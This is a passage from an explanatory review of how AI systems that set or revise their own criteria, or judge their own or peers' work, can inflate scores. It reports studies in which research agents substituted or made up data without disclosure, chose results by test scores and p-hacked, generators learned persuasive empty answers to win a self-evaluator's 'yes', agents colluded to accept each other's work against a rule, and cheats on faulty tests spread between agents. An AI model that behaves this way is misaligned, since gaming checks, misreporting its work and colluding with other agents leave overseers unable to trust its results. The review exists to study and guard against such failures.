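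Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully settle their criteria before judging outputs, and they doubt that more time would change this. They compare the process to teachers revising a marking scheme as they find common errors. The proper-noun example is more troubling than the hashtag one. The hashtag question revealed an ambiguity in the task, and either answer could have been right. In the proper-noun case, the participants lowered the standard towards what the model was already doing, although the task had not changed. That may have been sensible if the original rule was unrealistic, but a model judging its own work could excuse any common fault in the same way.

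*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and models revise criteria. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten people who had used services like theirs and five language models wrote criteria for requests about nutrition or algebra. They then read three answers to each request and revised their criteria or added new ones.

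The people often added criteria in response to what was wrong or missing in the answers. After an answer recommended unsuitable diets, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling. The models' new criteria mostly described what the answers already contained. When the task was to give a student a hint, one model added a criterion for a step-by-step breakdown of the next steps, while a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step. The answers' contents influenced people too, and all three groups added criteria for features such as clear headings and lists after seeing answers that had them.

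An answer will meet criteria that describe it, so a model that revised its criteria this way after seeing its own work would drift towards full marks even if nothing rewarded it for that. Konstantinou and colleagues found a similar effect in software, where tests written after faulty code caught fewer of its faults. Szymanski and colleagues used models from 2024 and gave them only brief instructions, so newer models with better instructions might check more carefully for what is missing.

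### Fitting the standard to the candidate

In hiring experiments, people have changed criteria to justify a choice. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, ran three studies in which participants considered men and women for jobs stereotypically linked to one gender. Participants changed their view of what the job required to match the credentials of the applicant whose gender they preferred, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. For example, if a man applying to be a police chief has a degree and a woman has more street experience, an evaluator who wants a man can decide that the job needs a degree. If their credentials are swapped, the same evaluator can decide that it needs street experience.

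When participants committed to their criteria before learning an applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. This is strong evidence that the freedom to change the criteria caused the bias. But the commitment worked because participants did not yet know the applicant's gender, whereas a model writing criteria for its own work may already know what it does badly. Fixing the criteria early would stop the model from removing features from the criteria after failing to build them, but not from leaving out features it expected to fail to build.

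### Outcomes that change after registration

Medicine has tried to solve this problem by making researchers register their criteria. A clinical trial may measure survival, pain, days in hospital and many other outcomes. Before the trial starts, the researchers have to name the primary outcomes, which they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, and the secondary ones.

A short calculation shows why the order matters. Suppose that a treatment has no effect, that the trial measures 14 independent outcomes, and that each has a 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck. If the researchers name one outcome in advance, they have a 5% chance of a false success. If they can choose after seeing the results, the chance is

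1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51

or about one in two. Real outcomes are often related, which usually makes the chance smaller.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, and compared each report with the plan made before the trial. The trials had an average of about 14 registered outcomes. The researchers found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 reports. The reports correctly presented 76.3% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, that the trial researchers had not declared as new.

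Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correct if the researchers declared the change, because there are often good reasons to make one. They added two unplanned outcomes to their own study and disclosed this. Their figures therefore measure undisclosed changes, and cannot show why researchers made them or how often the changes made the treatment look better. An earlier review they cite found, based on the eight studies that had checked, that switching outcomes favoured significant results in half the trials.

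Registration did not prevent switching, but it gave outsiders something to compare the reports with. Detecting the changes did not ensure that anyone corrected them. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

### What AI research agents choose to report

AI systems that run whole research projects have similar freedom. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a task that would be new to both systems, which was to decide whether a row of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule.

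In one experiment, the systems had to choose 4 of 20 datasets to test their methods on. The datasets had five levels of difficulty but random names. When the instructions included the best earlier score on each dataset, The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest level 47.1% of the time, compared with 18.0% without those scores. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, whatever their difficulty.

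This is weak evidence of drift, because both systems chose before running any experiments of their own. The AI Scientist v2's preference looks more like lowballing, but that is also uncertain, because a high earlier score suggests an easy dataset but leaves less room for a new method to do better.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems would choose the measure that made their results look better by giving them two equally valid measures of accuracy and altering the test data so that one came out lower. They found no evidence of deliberate misuse. When the instructions listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both measures with others in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the set-up. Such choices make results hard to compare, but they don't look like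 attempts to raise the score.

The systems were much more influenced by results when choosing which version of a project to take forward. Researchers normally build a method with training data, use separate validation data to choose between versions, and save the test data for one final measurement. If they choose the version with the best test score, it may have won partly by luck, and its score will tend to be too high. Luo and colleagues took five versions from each of 20 projects and reversed their test scores, so that the version with the worst training and validation results seemed to do best on the test.

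| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The component that made the choice could see the test scores, so the systems' design allowed this bias.

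Both systems also sometimes replaced the test. In another 20 runs of each system, Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% accuracy in three runs. In those runs and two others, it had used only part of the data or made up new data, and its final papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. The logged reason in one of these two was faster training, so convenience may explain some of the substitutions.

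These systems used models that are now old, but newer agents are not consistently better. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that leading agents refused to select favourable results in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is more encouraging. Its researchers read all the code and model calls behind two papers written by agents and found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had abandoned their initial, more marketable claims for negative findings.

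Agents can also reach a favourable conclusion without visibly changing a criterion. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to choose whichever defensible result best matched a hypothesis. The estimates barely moved, but one agent reversed its verdict on the hypothesis. That agent had planned less explicitly rather than relaxing a criterion it had stated, so someone checking its report against its plan would have had less to compare.

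A sound analysis can still be one of many the agent could have chosen. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that giving agents different personas was enough to make them reach opposing conclusions from the same data. On one immigration dataset, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap in estimates between human researchers with different ideologies. The paper argues that the main problem is often selective reporting from many defensible analyses, and recommends comparing a reported result with the range of results those analyses would give.

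### Revising rubrics during training

A training method that revises its rubrics can use a fixed rule to decide which rubrics are better. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* describes one such method, RACE. One Qwen3-8B model writes both the answers and the rubrics, and a smaller model, which stays unchanged throughout training, scores the answers.

1. The model writes a rubric and eight answers for each request, and the judge scores the answers.
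2. If the scores differ enough, the model learns from them. If they are nearly equal even though the answers are varied, the system saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as evidence that the rubric needs work.
3. When too many groups of answers get uniformly high scores, the system switches to training the rubric writer.
4. The writer proposes new rubrics for the saved pairs. A rubric earns more reward, up to a limit, the further apart it places the two answers in their original order. When this reward stops improving, the system goes back to training the answers.

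The researchers compared rubrics for the same 100 requests from early and late in training. Criteria that only named a quality fell from 20.9% to 9.9% of the total, while those that included a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. The first measure is crude because it counts every criterion of 40 characters or fewer, including easily checked ones such as "The area is 144 square units".

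More specific criteria are not always better. One request was for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a given perimeter. Halfway through training, the rubric required a particular algebraic substitution, so it could have penalised a correct solution that used another method. The final rubric no longer required the substitution.

Another weakness is that the reward for rubrics preserves the old rubric's ranking of two answers, even though the system saved them because that rubric barely separated them. If the old ranking was wrong, a new rubric gets a higher reward for favoring the worse answer more strongly.

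RACE's rubrics scored 49.2 on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge can recognise better answers, while EvoLM's scored 46.0. This is some outside evidence that RACE's final rubrics were useful, but it doesn't show whether they were better than its early ones. Throughout RACE's training, all eight answers scored at least 0.8 in about three-quarters of the groups. The answers may have improved as the criteria became more demanding, or the criteria may have stayed too easy. Specificity is also only one aspect of a rubric's quality, and criteria can become repetitive during training, as EvoRubric's did.

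### A model that repairs its own instructions

In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) tested whether models could repair a flawed rubric without further training. He gave five models writing tasks with rubrics that contained a planted loophole, a note that any text including a certain word, such as "exorbitant", would get top marks. Each model wrote a text, assessed it against the rubric, rewrote the rubric, and then wrote a new text using the revised rubric.

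The trap word appeared in 59% of the first texts but only 3.2% of the final ones. Simply telling the models not to exploit the rubric left the rate at about 42%. Gallego also tested two coding agents on eight tasks each, with planted instructions such as to end every text with a question. The agents followed these instructions in 69% of cases at first and in none after rewriting them.

Another model scored the first and final writing samples against the original rubric without the loophole. The average score rose for four of the five models and stayed the same for the other, so the revision did not seem to make the writing worse.

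These results are weaker evidence of good judgement than they first appear. In Gallego's published example, the planted note was marked as internal and not for release, and the models had to write a version of the rubric for other models to use. They may have left the note out because of that label, not because they recognised the note as a flaw. The first prompt also told them to maximise their score, and nothing rewarded them for keeping the loophole. Gallego acknowledges that real flaws are often subtler. A model with a reason to keep an easy criterion or delete a hard one could use the same freedom to make the rubric worse.

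### How to tell improvement from loosening

Observers can tell whether a score changed because of the work or the criteria by keeping the old and new versions of both and scoring every combination. In the running example, the first version of the program has seven of the ten required features. The following table shows four ways its score could rise.

| What happens next | First version, old criteria | First version, new criteria | Second version, old criteria | Second version, new criteria |
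|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model relabels the three missing features as future improvements and builds nothing more | 7/10 | 7/7 | 7/10 | 7/7 |
| The model replaces the three missing features on the list with small extras it had already built | 7/10 | 10/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| The user tries the program and asks for two more features, and the model builds both along with two of the missing ones | 7/10 | 7/12 | 9/10 | 11/12 |
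| The user no longer wants one of the missing features, and the model builds the other two | 7/10 | 7/9 | 9/10 | 9/9 |

Someone who saw only the first version's score on the old criteria and the second version's score on the new ones would see a rise from 70% to at least 92% in every case. The other two columns help to explain it. The total change has two parts:

change in score = (second version − first version, both on the old criteria) + (new criteria − old criteria, both for the second version)

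When the model relabels the missing features, the entire 30-point rise comes from easier criteria. When the user asks for more features, the score rises by about 22 points, 20 of which come from better work. In this second case, the new criteria are also harder for the first version to meet, and its score falls from 70% to 58%.

An observer cannot tell from the scores alone whether a change in the criteria was justified. If the user stops wanting a feature, removing its criterion raises the first version's score from 70% to 78%, just as unjustified loosening might. The observer needs other evidence, such as a message from the user. The old criteria may also have been wrong, and better work could then score lower on them.

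The test is more informative when it uses answers of known quality. For example, the faulty ivermectin rubric gave a higher score to an answer written to exploit it than to the honest answer. A good revision should reverse that order, whereas making every criterion easier might raise the honest answer's score without lowering the exploitative answer's score.

RACE and Gallego's method each include part of this comparison. RACE scores old answers with new rubrics, but only to train the rubric writer. Gallego scored both old and new texts on the original rubric, which shows whether the writing improved but not whether the revised rubric was easier to satisfy.

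Scoring every combination also requires a record of what changed. Luo and colleagues asked a model to find faults in AI research projects, half of which had the fault in question. It was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it saw only the final paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the fault.

Some researchers now propose recording such changes routinely. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for language models used as judges, covers whether anyone changed the criteria after tuning the judge. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers could alter after seeing results, including what counts as a valid response and which of many measures to report. But an agent that plans less explicitly may never state its criteria, and then an observer has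 no earlier version to score the work against.

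## Whether the critic sides with the generator

Even good criteria that nobody changes fail if the critic is too lenient. In the running example, such a critic marks all ten features as met although the generator built only seven. The critic and the generator may have misread the same requirements, or the critic may favour text like its own. Training may have rewarded both of them for reaching a "yes", or they may have agreed to pass each other's work. Different evidence would point to each cause.

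| Reason for the lenient verdict | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Shared blind spots | The critic also passes the same mistake when an unrelated model makes it |
| Favouring its own text | The critic passes a mistake in its own work but rejects the same mistake in another model's work |
| Reward for agreeing | Scores from the critic keep rising during training while outside measures of quality stay flat or fall |
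| Deliberate agreement | The agents discuss passing each other's work, and pass faults they have noticed and would reject from a stranger |

A critic can also be lenient with all work, so researchers need to compare how it judges work from different authors. The early critic in Anthropic's coding system, which found real faults and then excused them, may have been lenient in this way.

### One model as author and judge

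*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration. One model acted as both judge and author for 23 college application essays written by people. In each round, it scored an essay from 1 to 10 using a human-written rubric, suggested improvements, and then rewrote the essay. After five rounds, three human annotators scored each version without seeing the others.

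With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge's scores then rose well above the annotators'. In the last round, the annotators' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation, which the rubric counted as one of its four qualities, was the only one that kept improving according to both. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and the annotators preferred its later versions to its middle ones.

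Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge exploited the same misreadings of the rubric. However, a blind spot in the model can't be the whole explanation, because another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw only one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ones. Sharing a conversation seems to have mattered more. The judge's scores diverged from the human ones when both roles saw the same number of earlier rounds, and more so when both saw three rounds instead of one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The critic in buddyMe was also more generous when it shared the generator's conversation.

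Nobody retrained the model during this experiment. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a system can adapt to a judge without retraining, because prompts and shared memory can carry a successful trick from one attempt to the next. Pan and colleagues used the same model as both generator and judge throughout, so their results don't show whether a different judge would have done better. Later studies have examined the possible causes separately.

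### Why agreement between copies is weak evidence

A model can be very consistent and still judge badly. Siro and colleagues found that when GPT-4o applied its own rubrics to summaries of biomedical papers, its scores agreed 92% of the time whether or not the instructions included examples. But when it scored such summaries with human-written rubrics, its scores correlated with human scores at only 0.14 to 0.30.

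Siro and colleagues also had other models apply a rubric written by Llama. The correlations between models' scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 for replies in casual conversation, but from −0.19 to 0.39 for the biomedical summaries. The researchers describe each model as having its own "evaluation dialect". Models seem to agree on what makes a conversation flow, but not on what makes a technical summary accurate, so a model's agreement with itself is least informative for the tasks that depend most on factual accuracy.

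A short calculation shows why. Suppose that a generator gets 70% of tasks right, and that the critic passes all the correct work along with a share m of the faulty work. Then

P(work is right, given that it passed) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3m)

If the critic misses 20% of the faults, a pass raises the chance that the work is right from 70% to 92%. If the critic is a copy of the generator and misses 80% of its faults, a pass raises the chance only to 74%. A copy that shared every misunderstanding would pass everything, so its verdict would add no information.

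Using a different model as the critic helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as the right answer. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then k judges are worth

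effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with φ = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong on the same question. Hard questions explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

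*SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, reports that judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By Kohli's formula, two judges from the same family count as about 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families as about 1.5. Two identical copies (φ = 1) count as one.

Some researchers now check a critic by having a judge model from another company score the same work. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) reports such a check for a method that alternates between training a critic and training a generator. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 training outputs and, for 89.5% of the prompts, chose the same best output out of four as the original judge. This agreement makes it unlikely that the reward mainly reflected one judge's quirks, but both judges could have made the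 same mistakes.

### Whether judges favour their own work

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges apply a rubric more generously to their own answers. They looked at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated

self-preference ratio = share the judge wrongly passes in its own work / share it wrongly passes in unrelated models' work

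A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Twelve models judged three kinds of criteria: simple instructions that a script can check, such as a ban on commas; hidden tests that a program had to pass; and the medical criteria from HealthBench. For the HealthBench criteria, a majority vote of five judges was used as the correct verdict. The ratios for six of the judges were as follows.

| Judge | Simple instructions | Program tests | Medical criteria |
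|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |

For simple instructions, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio for program tests was 20, but it judged 97% of those tests correctly, so the ratio compares mostly low error rates. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the five-judge panel did, after allowing for its general strictness. The smallest Gemma model scored itself almost 11 points higher, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for their own work.

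Concrete criteria reduce the bias in some cases but don't remove it. Judges favoured their own answers much more when choosing between two answers than when checking one answer against criteria, though the bias was about as low when they gave one overall mark. Within HealthBench, the bias was relatively low for criteria about following instructions and higher for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. But program tests produced the largest ratios, even though they are as concrete as criteria can be. A judge has to predict what a program will do, whereas it can check for commas by reading. A criterion therefore seems to help most when the judge can check it directly.

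GPT-5 may also have passed its own faulty programs because it misunderstood the problem both when writing and when judging them, rather than because it favoured them. Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were for the twelve judges on average, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. This doesn't rule out mistakes peculiar to GPT-5, so the ratio could reflect those as well as favouritism.

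*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a control to separate a judge's preference for its own work from poor judgement. Earlier experiments had counted how often a judge preferred its own answer to a better one. The control replaces the judge's answer with another model's equally poor answer to the same question. If the judge prefers that answer just as often, it is judging badly but not favouring itself.

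They reproduced four earlier studies with this control. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and half of the results lost statistical significance. On one set of everyday requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of being the better one, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers an average 43.5% chance, 22.9 points more than it gave other models', so some models do favour themselves. Llama's verdicts are still a problem for anyone who relies on them, because it also gave other models' inferior answers about a 32% chance and so often prefers poor work whoever wrote it.

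Models may also judge work differently when told it is their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, which removed writing style from the comparison. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. When they weren't told who had made a selection, they showed no overall preference for their own, after the researchers adjusted for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

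The researchers then labelled some selections as "your own selection" and others as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Models gave their own selections an average score of 4.92 when these were labelled as their own and 4.50 when they were labelled as another model's. For other models' selections, the averages were 4.91 and 4.48. The label therefore affected scores far more than the true author did, and all ten judges scored work higher when it carried the "own" label. This suggests that telling a model to check its own work could make it more lenient, and that hiding the author's identity is an easy precaution. Hiding it would not correct a misunderstanding that the author and critic share.

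### Training that rewards a "yes"

A generator can also learn what makes a critic approve its output. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that a model and its evaluator often come to share blind spots as they adapt to each other. Rentschler and Roberts show in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) how training a generator on a critic's judgments can succeed at first and then fail.

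In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, was trained to solve primary-school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. After writing a solution, the model read it and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did for a model trained with the correct answers.

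When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. Some merely asserted that their answer was "the only logical conclusion", and others repeated the final answer many times. The generator had learned to get high scores from the evaluator with persuasive wording instead of correct solutions.

A panel of evaluators did not prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the generator itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually fell again because most of the evaluators accepted the same empty reasoning. Accuracy also peaked and then began to fall in runs with SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 as the single fixed evaluator. So a generator can exploit an evaluator even when the evaluator is a different model and doesn't change during training.

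Including the correct answers to a few problems in the evaluator's instructions made a large difference. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of problems had known answers and declined only slightly when 1% did. Because only the evaluator received these answers, the generator could not limit its honest work to the problems with a real check.

The form of the reward may help to explain why so few answers were enough. The logarithm is close to zero for a confident yes but strongly negative for a confident no. Suppose an empty but persuasive solution gets a probability of 0.99 when the evaluator doesn't know the answer and 0.0001 when it does, while an honest solution gets 0.95 in both cases. Without known answers, the persuasive solution earns −0.01 and the honest one −0.05, so persuasion pays better. With known answers for 1% of problems, the persuasive solution earns an average of

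0.99 × (−0.01) + 0.01 × (−9.21) = −0.10

and honesty pays better. Rentschler and Roberts also did not divide the rewards by their spread, as many training algorithms do, which would have shrunk these rare, large penalties. One percent might therefore be too little in other systems. The experiment also used problems with a single correct answer, and it is harder to say what would serve as a known answer for an essay.

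A generator and a critic can be trained together without this outcome. Li and colleagues found that alternating between training EvoLM's rubric writer and its answering model led to better answers than training the rubric writer first. EvoLM rewards rubrics for distinguishing between answers, so a rubric that gave every answer full marks would have earned nothing. A separate model also did the scoring. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but they suggest that what the critic or rubric writer is rewarded for matters more than whether it trains alongside the generator.

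A more capable critic may also help. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports creative-writing experiments with judges of different sizes. Among judges that answered without reasoning first, training a 4-billion-parameter model with larger ones produced better writing, even when the judges were all bigger than the model. But judges that did well on a fixed test were not always equally useful as a source of reward. A fixed test contains ordinary answers, whereas a model in training keeps producing new ones, including any that the judge wrongly scores highly.

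### What deliberate agreement would look like

The lenient verdicts in the studies so far can be explained without an agreement between the generator and the critic. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that could make such an agreement. In each round, both agents look for bugs in a piece of code, send each other short messages, and then accept or reject each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received the complete record of its partner's work. But messages are limited to 200 characters, and the records run from 2,000 to 24,000. An agent that follows the rules therefore always has to reject, although accepting usually earns more points.

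Cahyono took this game from an earlier study by Shi and colleagues, in which both agents broke the rule in 94% of runs across ten models. Some pairs agreed openly to do this. In one of Cahyono's runs, a Gemini agent wrote to its partner, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In other pairs, an agent privately decided that a summary was enough. Cahyono selected 45 pairs that had already begun accepting each other's work, and nine of them had openly agreed to do so beforehand. The next table shows how often both agents accepted after conditions changed.

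| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never had a reward never accepted each other's work, so the reward was needed to start the behaviour. After that, the agents' memories sustained it. When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one agent with a newcomer, the newcomer always rejected the other agent's work, but the remaining agent still accepted the newcomer's in 56% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the agents in most pairs with a newcomer soon accepted each other's work.

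These results suggest that the agents had not made a pact to protect each other. The remaining agents kept accepting work from a stranger, and one model did so just as often when Cahyono told it about the replacement. When Cahyono lifted the limit on messages and planted faulty work, agents that had been breaking the rule accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They seem to have learned that a summary was good enough, but they still rejected bad work when they could see it. Accepting a summary is a failure to apply a criterion, but even an open agreement to relax a rule that nobody could follow is different from agreeing to pass work that both agents know is bad.

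A critic would give stronger evidence of deliberate collusion if it noticed a fault, passed it for a partner who returned the favour, and rejected the same fault from anyone else. Managers who tolerated slack in return for effort made a similar exchange, knowing what they were giving up. Cahyono's agents did not know what they were giving up, because they could not see the full record of the work they were accepting.

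### How one accepted cheat spreads

A critic's verdict can also influence agents other than the one it judges. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to write code to suit the tests, and to report any task they could not complete. In most experiments, the critic was an automatic check that accepted any program that passed the visible tests, including one that cheated.

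Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of each member's code and whether the check had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. While the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included that sentence, and team members with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 when it was removed.

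Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A strict critic can therefore correctly reject a cheat and still leave it in the record, where other agents can learn from it.

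Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which fits the large effect of the label. The cheat also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many agents copied cheats that the critic had rejected. Correct programs always failed in these experiments, so cheating was the only way to get accepted, which probably made any working method more attractive than on an ordinary task.

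The timing of a warning mattered. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it showed that the cheat had been accepted. Memory also mattered, as it did for Cahyono's pairs. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

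Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours but no verdicts. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating did not always persist.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, whereas every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the percentages don't measure how often cheating spreads in ordinary use. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, bad behaviour also seems to have spread between agents in a real incident, though the agents it reached may already have been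 looking for ways to cheat.

The agents in Vaid's experiments did not write their own criteria. If they had, and a critic had accepted one agent's easy rubric, the rest of the team could have followed that example in the same way. Each agent's rubric would then have looked normal beside the others.

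## How far findings about people carry over to AI systems

Much of the case for incentives and review comes from experiments on students, managers and tree planters. The results depended on these people gaining from an easy target, knowing more than their superiors about what they could do, finding effort burdensome, caring to some extent about honesty or reputation, and in some cases expecting good results to raise their later targets. Any of these conditions may be missing in an AI system, in which case the findings may not apply.

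Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that economics already has the right tools for AI systems that delegate work to one another. In a principal–agent problem, one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) that knows more and may have different aims. Whether an AI system fits this description depends on the setting. Training changes the model itself, but an agent on a single task only reads its instructions. An agent with lasting memory also has notes from earlier tasks.

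| Condition | Model in training | Agent on a single task | Agent with lasting memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from an easy target | Yes, if its own criteria affect the reward | Only through its instructions and earlier training | Yes, if it has a goal that later quotas or resources affect |
| Private knowledge of ability | Little, because the developer can test it repeatedly | Some, but it tends to be overconfident | More, if its notes record past results |
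| Cost of effort | Only if the reward or a limit penalises long work | Limits on time and tokens | The same limits, plus any future workload it wants to avoid |
| Concern for honesty or reputation | Only what training has produced so far | Trained honesty, which instructions can override | The same, plus a track record that others can check |
| A future in which targets rise | Only if the reward covers several rounds | No | Yes, if its goals extend beyond the current task |

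### A gain from an easy target

In training, a reward works like a bonus, except that a person must know about a bonus to respond to it, while a reward changes a model either way. The finding that people set low targets when those earn the largest bonus should therefore also apply to models whose own criteria affect their reward. The remedy, which is to give the largest bonus for an honest forecast, should apply too.

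A model isn't updated during a single task, and a promised bonus is only text. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) gave agents 60 tasks, such as finding a time for a meeting. Some instructions added that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. Agents succeeded on 86.7% of tasks with this message and 90.0% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.62). The test had little room to show an effect, because agents solved every task in three of the four categories. The success rate rose to 100% in another part of the experiment, but in that part Su gave the valuable tasks to a stronger model with more time to think and allowed a second attempt at any task.

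Payoffs seem to matter more when they determine which option is best. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a game about moral hazard, the temptation to skip effort that nobody sees and that mainly benefits others. Each agent had to choose from several options, one of which was secretly unsafe. A model could keep a reward of 0.35 for itself, or give it up and pay a cost k to find out which of its partner's options was unsafe. In one version, a script played the partner, and the team succeeded only if the model paid. Success was worth 1 point, of which the model received a share α, so paying benefited the model only if

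α > 0.35 + k

With k = 0.10, for example, the model needed more than 45% of the benefit.

Each model made 3,015 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just below the threshold and always paid when it was just above. When paying lost them points, Claude Fable 5 still paid in 97.9% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, although both had worked out the payoffs correctly. Their explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. But how often Fable paid depended on the set-up. When it played the whole game with another agent, it paid in 55.6% of cases when paying was free and 5.6% when it cost 0.15.

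A model that proposes a target is also choosing between options with different payoffs. Some models might therefore propose a lower target when told that it pays more, even if a promised bonus doesn't make them work harder.

### Private knowledge of ability

Rauba and colleagues point out that a supervising agent cannot see all the text another agent has read or interpret the numbers that make up its model, and cannot always read its reasoning. But the supervised agent may not know its own abilities either.

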